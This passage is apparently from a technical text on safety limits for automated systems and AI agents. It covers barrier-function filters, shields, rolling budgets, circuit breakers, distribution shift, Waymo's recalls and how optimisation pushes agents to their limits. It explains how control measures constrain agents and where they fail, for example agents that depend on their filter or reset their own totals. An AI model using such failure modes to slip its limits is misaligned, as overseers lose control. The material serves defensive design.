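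The false orders began because of the installation error and the untested code. Staff also overlooked 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened. They later made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated the old function there too. The loss became so large because there was no total limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that pace, a working limit of $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second.

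Knight is a less exact example of accumulation than MCAS because the price limit did not apply to the orders in question. But applying it to every order would still not have capped the total. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule.

### Invariant sets

To keep a system from getting trapped, a limit has to exclude states that are still harmless but from which the system can no longer avoid harm. The remaining states form an invariant set, which means that from any state in the set, the system can always act to stay inside it.

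A braking car provides a simple example. Suppose a car travels towards a wall at speed *v* and can slow down by at most *b*. It needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, this is 400 divided by 10, or 40 metres.

The rule "keep the distance to the wall at or above the stopping distance, *v*²/2*b*" defines an invariant set. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance both shrink at *v* metres per second, so a car that starts with enough room to stop still has enough as it brakes. The more obvious rule, "keep the distance to the wall above zero", does not define an invariant set. A car 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second obeys it, but will hit the wall at 10 metres per second even under full braking.

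Halving the deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared doubles the stopping distance to 80 metres. Neither distance includes a margin for error, since a car that starts braking at the original rate exactly 40 metres from the wall stops just as it reaches the wall.

The same reasoning gives the shop a better rule for its replacements: "Open promises for Friday may not exceed 50 times the number of packing days left." This rule blocks the 151st promise on Wednesday morning, whereas "No parcel may be late" detects the failure only on Friday evening. The stricter rule blocks promises that look harmless at the time, so customers and staff may find it hard to understand unless the shop explains the calculation.

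For most systems, finding the invariant set takes more than a line of algebra. Control barrier functions and shielding are two ways to construct such a set and keep the system inside it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a number, calculated from the state, that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Engineers write it as *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) credits the method to Ames and colleagues, who published it in 2017. For the car, *h* is the distance to spare:

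$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where *d* is the distance to the wall.

The method limits how fast *h* may fall. At every moment, the action *u* must satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes if the system takes action *u* in state *x*, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when it is large, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. If *h* starts above zero and the system always meets the condition, *h* therefore never goes below zero.

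A safety filter applies this condition to the actions that another controller proposes. If the proposed action meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest action that does:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The expression between the double bars is the size of the correction, so the filter changes the action as little as it can.

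For the car, the action is the acceleration *a*, which is negative when the car brakes. Working out the rate of change of *h* turns the condition into

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose α is 0.5 per second and the driving program always proposes to hold the speed at 20 metres per second, an acceleration of zero. The filter then acts as follows:

| Distance to the wall | Distance to spare, *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter does |
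|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | +5 m/s² | Nothing |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² | Nothing, but it would block any acceleration |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brakes at half strength |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | Brakes fully |

A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. With a very large α, it does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard.

In May 2026, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* reported a test on CartPole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole. A system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning broke the safety limit in 23.0 percent of steps. With a barrier filter, the system never broke the limit, and its average reward was 88.6, compared with 88.5 without the filter. A system trained with a penalty for violations still broke the limit in 21.8 percent of steps, and its average reward fell to 54.4,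 with large differences between runs. Each of these three methods had only three training runs on this simple task, so the filter's result is encouraging but far from proof that it would work on harder systems.

A safety filter can keep a system safe while preventing it from doing its job. In one experiment in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a robot arm spilled the contents of a bag it was lifting. A filter that switched abruptly between the robot's normal controller and a safe one prevented the spill, but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes filtered systems that circle endlessly or stop in the wrong place. The original controller pushes the system towards its goal while the filter pushes it away from an obstacle, and the two can cancel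 out. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by adjusting the controller and the filter together.

An agent can also come to depend on its filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) tested simulated robots in 1,000 random environments. Robots trained with a filter performed well while it was on and much worse after the researchers removed it. Robots whose training also rewarded safe behaviour performed better without the filter. A good record with a filter in place therefore gives little evidence about what the agent would do if the filter failed.

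### Shielding

Barrier functions suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as speed and distance, while shielding suits systems that move between distinct states, such as a ticket that is open, promised or closed. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) cites an early paper on shielding, *Shield synthesis*, by Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues.

A shield enforces a temporal rule, which is a rule about what may happen over time. The shop's rule might be that every replacement promised for Friday leaves the warehouse by Friday evening. A computer can work backwards from it:

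1. It marks every state that breaks the rule. Here, this is any state on Friday evening with a parcel still unpacked.
2. It marks every earlier state from which no action can reliably avoid the marked ones. With 50 parcels a day, this includes Friday morning with more than 50 promises open.
3. It repeats this step for earlier and earlier states until it finds no more to mark. Thursday morning with more than 100 promises is marked, and so is Wednesday morning with more than 150.
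4. For each unmarked state, it lists the actions that cannot lead to a marked one.

The unmarked states form an invariant set, and the lists of safe actions are the shield. If 150 promises are open on Wednesday morning, the list for that state doesn't include "promise Friday", but it may still include "offer a refund" and "promise Monday".

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that carries out these calculations before the agent runs. It first reduces the model to the features that matter for the rule, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states. Twenty such features produce about a million states, and forty produce about a trillion. The shop's shield needs the day and the number of open promises, but not the customer's name.

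The designer can then apply the shield before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield shows the agent only the safe actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose from all actions and replaces an unsafe choice using the designer's substitution rule, for example by changing a promise for Friday to a promise for Monday. The post-shield is easier to add to an existing agent, but the designer has to make sure that the agent's messages match the substituted action, or the agent might still tell the customer "Friday".

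The calculation is harder when events are random, such as when the packing line sometimes breaks down. The designer can assume that breakdowns always happen at the worst possible moment. The resulting guarantee covers every outcome in the model, but the shield may forbid a lot of useful work. The designer can instead permit actions that have a small probability of leading to a violation. But these small risks can add up even if each action stays within its limit, so a continuously running agent needs a bound on the total risk over its whole period of operation.

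### Dependence on a correct model

Barrier functions and shields rely on a model that predicts what each action will do. If the model is wrong, their guarantees may not hold. Suppose a controller assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared and waits to brake until the car is 40 metres from the wall, but the road is wet and the car can slow at only 2.5. It will hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. The calculated *h* will fall below zero on the way, which reveals the error, but by then the car is already braking as hard as it can. If the brakes also take half a second to respond, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow.

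The warehouse has the same problem. If a quarter of its packers are ill and it can pack only 38 parcels a day, 150 promises on Wednesday morning are already 36 more than it can keep, even though the shield has approved each one.

In the Koopman study, how well the filter worked across tasks depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. This suggests that designers should measure prediction error directly, and that a filter should leave a larger safety margin when the error grows. Some uncertainty can't be measured this way. In *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots*, Paudel, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider robots that map a building as they explore it. Such a robot has no information about obstacles beyond the edge of its map, so the paper treats movement into unexplored space as a danger in itself.

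*Safety with Agency* describes a filter that learns from repeated trials how safe each action is in each state, so it needs no equations for how the system moves. This is useful for machines that are too complicated to describe with equations, but the filter may misjudge situations that the trials did not cover.

The lack of a good model is more serious for an agent that deals with people. Ferrando (2025) notes in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that formal methods usually assume complete and accurate models. Nobody has an equation for how customers will respond to a refund. The shop can build a reliable shield for its packing capacity and payment records, but not for replies that might lead an angry customer to hurt someone. Even an accurate model can become outdated when conditions change, as the next section discusses.

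### Budgets, rate limits and circuit breakers

A cumulative budget requires much less prediction. The shop does not have to know how customers behave in order to stop the day's refunds at $20,000. Before each payment, the payment system checks that

$$S + R + c \le B$$

where *S* is the amount already paid in the period, *R* the amount set aside for payments still in progress, *c* the new payment and *B* the budget. *R* is easy to forget. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but the SEC found that these did not count exposure from outstanding orders. If two copies of the refund agent check the same balance at the same moment, each may find enough money for its own payment, and together they may exceed the budget. The system should therefore reserve the money before the agent pays.

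Designers also have to choose which refund totals to limit. A limit of $100 per order, instead of per ticket, would have blocked the second $96 refund on the coffee machine. It would not stop a customer from claiming refunds on ten separate orders, so the shop might add a limit per customer. A thief who has taken over 50 accounts could stay within both limits, and the fraud would show up only in the total for the whole shop.

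The period a budget covers matters as much as its amount. Suppose the shop normally refunds $12,000 a day and sets a daily budget of $20,000. If the total resets at midnight, a faulty agent could pay out $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. A rolling window, which always covers the last 24 hours, prevents this. Either way, the agent could still spend the whole budget in a few minutes. An hourly limit of $2,000 would slow it down, but on its own would allow $48,000 in a day. With both limits on rolling windows, a faulty agent would need at least nine hours to use up the daily budget, which gives staff time to notice.

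The American rule that Knight broke also applies limits over different periods. Brokers must block orders that would exceed a preset total, erroneous orders that exceed price or size limits individually or "over a short period of time", and orders that appear to be duplicates.

Small errors can still add up without exceeding the daily budget. If the agent overpays by $3 on each of 2,000 tickets, it loses $6,000 a day. Added to $12,000 in fair refunds, that is still under the budget, but it comes to about $2.2 million a year. A monthly limit set closer to the normal total might catch the overpayments, but it could also block fair refunds in December. A budget limits the loss but doesn't identify which payments are wrong, so the shop still needs to check a sample of tickets.

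A rate limit restricts how often an agent may act, or how much it may spend, in a given period, and the agent can continue as soon as it is back under the limit. A circuit breaker stops the agent until someone or something resets it, so it is better suited to faults that won't clear on their own. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for its router. The router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault, and they had no clear instructions about when to disconnect it.

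The breaker can trip before the total grows large. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have very quickly exposed millions of child orders for 212 parent orders. Similarly, the shop could halt the agent whenever refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid. Such a mismatch is stronger evidence of a fault than high volume. If the manufacturer recalls a kettle, refunds may rise tenfold for good reasons, and a breaker that responds only to volume will stop the agent just when customers need it.

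A breaker should be reset only when there is evidence that whatever tripped it is gone. MCAS became available again five seconds after the pilots used their trim switches, even though the false sensor reading remained, so their attempts to correct the aircraft also allowed the next activation. The revised software waits until the measured angle has fallen. For the refund agent, the shop should assign the reset to someone who can examine the payments and isn't judged on how many tickets the agent closes. The agent must not be able to reset the total, even indirectly by opening a new session or restarting after a crash.

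Stopping an agent as soon as it reaches a limit can leave a harmful situation that it can no longer fix. Suppose an agent handles the return of a coffee machine by cancelling the customer's order and then refunding her payment. If the daily budget runs out between the two steps, the customer has neither the machine nor her money. The payment system should reserve the refund before the agent cancels the order, so that the agent starts only tasks it can finish. For a car on a motorway, stopping immediately may be dangerous, so the car needs a backup controller that can take it somewhere safe.

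## Distribution shift: fixed limits in changed conditions

Suppose that when the online shop chose its $100 refund cap, 2 percent of refund claims were fraudulent, the average claim was $60, and the agent could not tell fraudulent claims from honest ones. Out of every 1,000 claims, it paid 20 fraudulent ones and lost $1,200. The shop accepted this loss in exchange for quick service. A year later, 8 percent of claims are fraudulent. Under the same cap, the agent now pays 80 fraudulent claims in every 1,000 and loses $4,800.

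This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was designed or tested and those in which it runs. An envelope fails this way when its limits were adequate for the conditions the designers assumed but not for those the agent now faces. The refund cap was a reasonable choice that later became a bad one, unlike the uncapped store credit, which was a mistake from the day the shop wrote its rules.

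The shop would not detect the change through its budgets. It pays about 200 claims a day, totaling $12,000. If the number of honest claims stays the same, the extra fraud raises the daily total to only about $12,800, far below the $20,000 budget. Lowering the cap would not help much either. To bring the loss back to $1,200 per 1,000 claims, the shop would need a cap low enough to reduce the average fraudulent refund to $15, and most honest customers would then have to wait for staff.

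### What can change

In the simplest case, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this covariate shift and gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The cause may be outside the machine, such as more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, or inside it, such as a camera that has begun to blur.

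The rise in fraud is harder to handle than a covariate shift if thieves write the same kind of ticket as honest customers. A ticket with the same wording and photograph is now four times as likely to be fraudulent, so the right response to it may have changed.

The effects of actions can also change, as they did for the car that braked on a wet road. The refund agent promises a replacement by Friday, as it always has, but the shop's new courier takes two days longer.

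Sometimes the agent changes while the world stays the same. The differences between models in the tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company could more than double its agent's rate of oversteps by replacing the model, without changing any limits. Updating a tool can also make a limit too loose. If the shop's payment tool starts to report amounts in the customer's currency, a cap of 100 allows a British customer a refund of £100, which is more than $100.

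The shop needs a different test for each of these changes. It can detect changes in the agent by running last year's tickets through the updated version and comparing the answers, but this won't tell it anything about new customers. Comparing this month's tickets with last year's shows whether the inputs look different. To detect the slower courier, the shop has to check what happened after the agent acted.

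### Shifts that the agent causes

An agent that pays any plausible claim under $100 within a minute will attract people who make false but plausible claims for $95. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback, and calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it was supposed to predict. The shop measured its fraud rate before launch, when thieves were dealing with human staff, so that rate was a doubtful basis for a cap on an agent.

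Measuring again after launch helps, but only if people do not react too strongly to each adjustment. Suppose the shop sets its cap every month at $120 minus $10 for each percentage point of fraud in the previous month, and every $10 of cap attracts half a percentage point of fraud. A $100 cap leads to 5 percent fraud, so the shop lowers the cap to $70. Fraud falls to 3.5 percent, and the cap rises to $85. The swings shrink until the cap settles at $80, with 4 percent fraud.

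Now suppose every $10 of cap adds 1.2 percentage points to the fraud rate. A $100 cap leads to 12 percent fraud, and the shop's rule cuts the cap to zero. The fraud disappears, so the rule sets the next cap at $120. That leads to even more fraud than the $100 cap did, and the cap never settles.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For certain well-behaved problems, repeated retraining converges if the model affects the data weakly enough. The resulting model may not be the best one available, because each round fits the latest data without accounting for the model's own effect on them. A shop that understood how thieves respond to the cap might choose a different one from the $80 it reaches by adjusting monthly.

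### Leaving the operational design domain

A self-driving vehicle's ODD is supposed to deal with changed conditions, but the vehicle can check it only through its sensors, as on the foggy road described earlier. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows how designers express conditions as measurable values for a self-parking car. The paper divides fog into five bands by visibility in metres and counts rain as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour. As the car drives, it assigns a value to each condition at its current time and place and compares that value with the limit.

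They also propose refining the limits with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules learned from simulated drives. The tree can capture combinations of conditions, such as speed and rain, that separate ranges miss. Somebody still has to check the rules, because under some light conditions two of the rules in their own example disagree about whether a car doing 60 km/h in light rain is inside the ODD.

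In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) describe automated trucks whose ODD includes motorways and excludes heavy snowfall. To respond safely to a snowstorm, a truck must measure the snow correctly, determine that it has left its ODD, and carry out a fallback manoeuvre. If it underestimates the snow, it will keep driving in weather it was not designed for. Loba and colleagues therefore suggest that operators track how often the system fails to detect snowfall. If the system misses too much, they can improve the sensors or narrow the ODD.

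They regard ODD exits as inevitable in an open context. A truck may set off in clear weather and meet snow that nobody forecast, and it can't leave the motorway at once. Rare exits also become routine for a large fleet. If one trip in 10,000 unexpectedly leaves the ODD, a fleet making 50,000 trips a day will average five exits a day. If the monitor misses 2 percent of them, one exit will go unrecognised about every ten days.

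An envelope can work as intended even when a vehicle leaves its ODD. A truck that detects heavy snow and comes to a safe stop has done what its designers wanted. A truck that misclassifies heavy snow as light snow has left its ODD without detecting the change. A truck that hits a parked car on a clear, dry day has failed inside its ODD, and a better weather monitor would not have prevented the crash.

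### Waymo's flood and construction-zone recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in May and June 2026. The recalls meant changing software and operating rules. No customer had to bring in a car, because Waymo owns all the affected vehicles.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the vehicle away, injuring no one.

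Waymo responded the same day by narrowing what it calls the "approved scope of operation". It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the filing of 6 May covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy.

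The other recall concerned freeway construction zones. Waymo had offered freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only since 2025, according to the CBS News article *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it kept track of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

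Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and filed the recall of 3,871 vehicles on 17 June. It said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

In an amended filing of 2 July, Waymo reported that it had begun installing new software on 16 June and had resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update. The software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the vehicle when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a vehicle that had entered one.

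The recall filings fit best with failures inside the ODD, which Waymo then narrowed, so neither recall is good evidence of an unrecognised ODD exit. In San Antonio, the vehicle detected the water but responded too weakly. Waymo did not state whether flooded roads were already outside the ODD, but its interim restriction excluded "additional operating conditions", which suggests that it had previously allowed driving on those roads in that weather. On the freeways, some vehicles did fail to recognise construction zones, but this would be an unrecognised ODD exit only if the ODD excluded such zones, and Waymo did not state that it did.

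It is also uncertain whether conditions had shifted. Floods and roadworks are not new, and the filings do not describe what Waymo had tested. The failures may have been defects or specification gaps from the start. In both cases, though, Waymo's permission to drive depended on an assumption about what the software could handle, and that assumption proved wrong on the road.

The June software did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department noted that three vehicles had entered a construction zone despite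 the earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets.

On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, which Rivers reported as covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy. A separate federal inquiry concerned its vehicles passing stopped school buses. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Eleven incidents in six weeks show that the June update was not enough, though it may still have helped, because the incident rate depends on how many freeway miles the vehicles drove.

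Waymo was right to narrow the scope first and repair the software afterwards. The flood restriction took effect on the day of the accident, while the construction-zone software arrived about nine weeks after the first event in Phoenix. But a ban on freeways also stops all the ordinary trips the vehicles could have made safely.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input can be inside the ODD and still be unlike anything the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recognition system in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the system's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may still go unrecognised because it appeared in only a few training images. A monitor that checks only for the roads and weather listed in the ODD will not flag the rare sign.

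Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify such inputs directly. A detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The score may be based on the model's uncertainty or on the distance between the input and the most similar training examples. After a flag, the system can slow down, request human input or switch to a fallback behavior.

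Detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs and flag some ordinary ones. Suppose that 20 of the shop's 2,000 daily tickets are of a kind the agent has never handled, and that a detector flags 90 percent of these and 5 percent of the others. It will catch 18 unfamiliar tickets and miss two, but also flag 99 ordinary ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged tickets will be unfamiliar, and staff may stop reading them carefully. If the shop raises the threshold so that the detector flags only 1 percent of ordinary tickets, false alarms will fall to about 20 a day. But if the detector then catches only 60 percent of the unfamiliar tickets, it will miss eight instead of two.

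An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. A complaint written in verse, for example, may contain a simple claim. A detector that looks only at inputs cannot find a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. If thieves copy the tickets of honest customers, the detector will give the fraudulent claims low scores however many arrive.

The shop can find this kind of change by checking outcomes. Suppose it investigates 100 randomly chosen refunds and raises an alarm if at least six were fraudulent. If the fraud rate is 2 percent, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.5 percent. If it rises to 8 percent, the chance of an alarm is about 82 percent. This method assumes that investigators can tell which claims were fraudulent, but it doesn't require anyone to predict how thieves will word their claims.

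### Why a trained cost limit may stop holding

In reinforcement learning, a changed environment can undo a limit that training had enforced. The budget *d* in a CMDP applies to expected cost, which depends on the dynamics, the probabilities that determine what follows each action. If *P*₀ stands for the dynamics in training and *P*₁ for those in use, training can at best establish that

$$J_c(\pi, P_0) \le d$$

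This does not imply that the expected cost under *P*₁ is also within *d*.

For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 points for taking a fast route and 6 for taking a slow one. On dry ground it slips on 2 percent of fast trips and never on slow ones, and the budget allows an average of one slip per 100 trips. The best policy is to take the fast route half the time, for an average of 8 points. If rain raises the chance of slipping on the fast route to 6 percent, the same policy causes an average of three slips per 100 trips, three times the budget. Nothing will prompt the robot to change its policy unless somebody measures the slips.

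A small change in the dynamics can have a much larger effect on a system that acts continuously. Suppose a machine never leaves a safe state during training, but in use it has a 1 percent chance at each step of getting stuck in a bad state with a penalty of 1 point per step. If each step counts for 1 percent less than the one before, the expected total penalty rises from zero to about 50, out of a possible 100.

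Robust constrained reinforcement learning replaces the single model with a set of possible dynamics, *U*, and requires the policy to stay within budget for all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in U} J_r(\pi,P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in U} J_c(\pi,P) \le d$$

The policy must maximize its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case cost acceptable. Different conditions may produce these two worst cases. Heavy traffic might reduce the robot's reward the most, while rain might cause the largest increase in slips.

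If *U* includes every chance of slipping from 2 to 6 percent, the robot may take the fast route on only one trip in six. Preparing for rain this way lowers its average reward from 8 points to about 6.7. On dry days it now slips only once in 300 trips, so most of the budget goes unused.

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) tested the approach in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They trained simulated robots and then altered physical properties such as limb length. Policies trained against several altered versions of a robot kept to their constraints better than policies trained on a single version. This result supports the method for the kinds of changes the designers thought to include.

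A change outside *U* removes the guarantee again. If ice raises the chance of slipping to 10 percent, the cautious robot slips about 1.7 times per 100 trips and exceeds its budget. The designers could add ice to the set, but each addition makes the policy more cautious on ordinary days. If the set included a road where every fast trip ended in a slip, the robot could take the fast route on only one trip in 100. Choosing *U* therefore requires much the same foresight as writing the envelope.

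### Adjusting a limit as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a threshold after each outcome so that, over a long run, the system makes errors at a chosen rate, without requiring designers to foresee how conditions will change. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It extends conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees how often the interval contains the truth only if past and new cases are statistically interchangeable, and distribution shift breaks that assumption.

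The shop could apply the adaptive version to the agent's estimates of how much each customer is owed:

1. The shop chooses a target miss rate α, say 10 percent, and sets the working rate α₁ to the same value.
2. For claim *t*, the agent estimates the fair refund. The shop looks up the distance that a share 1 − αₜ of its past errors did not exceed. If 90 percent of past estimates were within $15 of the truth, an estimate of $80 gets an interval from $65 to $95.
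3. The agent pays without approval only if the top of the interval is no higher than $100. With a distance of $15, it can handle estimates of up to $85.
4. Staff later inspect the returned item and determine the fair amount. The shop records errₜ = 1 if this was outside the interval and errₜ = 0 if it was inside.
5. The shop updates the working rate before the next claim:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

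The step size γ determines how quickly the threshold moves. With γ = 0.005, a value that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which matches the target of one miss in ten.

If conditions change and 25 of the next 100 claims are misses, the working rate falls from 0.1 to 0.025. The interval must then cover 97.5 percent of past errors instead of 90 percent. If that raises the distance from $15 to $28, the agent can handle a claim on its own only when its estimate is $72 or less, so more claims go to staff. The written cap is still $100, but the effective limit is lower, even though no one has identified the cause of the errors.

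The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After *T* claims, the difference between the average miss rate and the target is exactly

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}|}{\gamma T}$$

The working rate can't move far outside the range from zero to one. If it falls below zero, the method uses an interval that contains every possible amount, so a miss is impossible and the rate rises again. If it goes above one, the interval is empty, so a miss is certain and the rate falls. The numerator therefore stays small while *T* grows, whatever happens to the customers. The result holds even if thieves choose their claims to cause as many misses as possible.

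The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With these settings, the difference is at most 181 divided by *T*. At 200 refunds a day, the shop has 2,000 outcomes after ten days, and the guarantee only places the average miss rate between about 1 and 19 percent. After 100 days, the range is about 9 to 11 percent. A larger γ would shorten the wait, but the limit would vary more from one claim to the next.

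An average also provides little information about any single claim. The method counts an estimate that is wrong by $16 and one that is wrong by $90 as one miss each. In principle, a system could meet the 10 percent target by giving an interval that contains every possible amount for nine out of ten claims and an empty interval for the tenth.

The agent can also meet its average target while being wrong about nearly every case in one group. The fair refund on a fraudulent claim is zero, so an interval from $45 to $75 misses it. If 80 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, the agent can miss all 80, miss another 20 among the 920 honest claims, and still meet a target of 10% misses. The shop can't set a separate threshold for fraudulent claims because it doesn't know in advance which ones they are. It could set one for a group it can identify, such as new accounts, but a group with five refunds a day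 would take more than a year to produce 2,000 outcomes.

All of this assumes that the shop learns whether each claim was legitimate soon after the agent acts. If returned goods take two weeks to arrive and be inspected, the agent will pay about 2,800 claims before the first one under the new conditions affects the threshold. Sometimes the true outcome is never recorded. A car that misjudges the fog may never get a reading of the true visibility, and if nobody questions a thief's claim, the shop records it as legitimate. The update then counts a miss as a success and relaxes the limit when it should tighten it. Investigating a random sample of refunds would reduce this error, provided that the recorded outcomes keep the same meaning over time.

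## Boundary-hugging: why optimisation uses up the safety margin

The refund agent can lose its room for error even if the shop's customers and rules stay the same. Suppose the shop can afford wrong payments on up to 5 percent of refund claims, and the agent starts at 2 percent. Each month the shop retrains it to resolve more claims, and the rate of wrong payments rises to 3 percent, then 4, then 4.9. The agent has never exceeded the limit, but it now would in a slightly worse month.

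This is boundary-hugging, the tendency of an optimised system to operate at or very near its limits. An agent at 4.9 percent is within the 5 percent limit, which the shop chose deliberately, and the shop would accept 4.9 if asked. This differs from breaking a limit, as when an agent refunds $140 despite a $100 cap, and from exploiting a specification gap, as when an agent gives away $400 in uncapped store credit.

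Designers can leave a margin, a deliberate distance between the enforced limit and the point where harm begins. Many also rely, perhaps without noticing, on unused budget, the distance between the system's usual behaviour and the limit. Optimisation uses up the unused budget. If the shop set its limit exactly where harm begins because the agent had always stayed well below that point, unused budget was its only protection.

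### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) from the introduction makes this precise. When the system takes action *a* in state *s*, it earns a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), incurs a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state with probabilities *P*. The model also specifies the probability of each starting state and a discount factor γ between zero and one. The expected totals for a policy π are then:

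$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The best permitted policy earns the highest expected reward within the budget *d*.

The theorem by Fan and colleagues that the introduction mentioned has three conditions. The numbers of states and actions are finite, at least one policy meets the budget, and every policy that would earn the highest reward without a budget exceeds it. Under these conditions, every best permitted policy costs exactly *d*. The proof is by contradiction:

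1. Suppose some best permitted policy, A, costs less than *d*.
2. Let B be a policy that earns the highest reward when there is no budget. B costs more than *d*. It also earns more than A, because otherwise A would be a highest-earning policy that meets the budget, which the conditions rule out.
3. Before each run, toss a weighted coin that selects B with a small probability λ and A the rest of the time. Expected reward and expected cost are then weighted averages of the two policies' figures.
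4. Any λ above zero earns more than A alone. If λ is small enough, the cost still fits within *d*, because A left some of the budget unused.
5. So A was not the best permitted policy after all.

A single policy that chooses actions from the current state alone, as the model requires, can replace a coin toss between policies before each run. It takes each action in each state as often, on average, as the coin toss would, so it has the same reward and cost.

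The argument needs no malice, deception or misunderstanding on the system's part. It relies only on the fact that unused budget is worth something.

### The price of a margin

Suppose an agent handles refund claims, and each claim is a separate run. The reward is the share of claims the agent permanently resolves, and the cost is the share on which it pays wrongly. A cautious policy has a reward of 0.70 and a cost of 0.02, while a generous one has a reward of 0.90 and a cost of 0.10. The cost budget is 0.05.

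If the agent uses the generous policy on a share *x* of claims, its cost is 0.02 + 0.08*x*. The cost reaches 0.05 when *x* is 0.375, which gives a reward of 0.775. Now suppose wrong payments become a fifth more common under every policy, perhaps because of one of the shifts described in the previous section.

| Policy | Share of claims handled generously | Reward | Cost as planned | Cost after the rise |
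|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Best within a budget of 0.04 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.048 |
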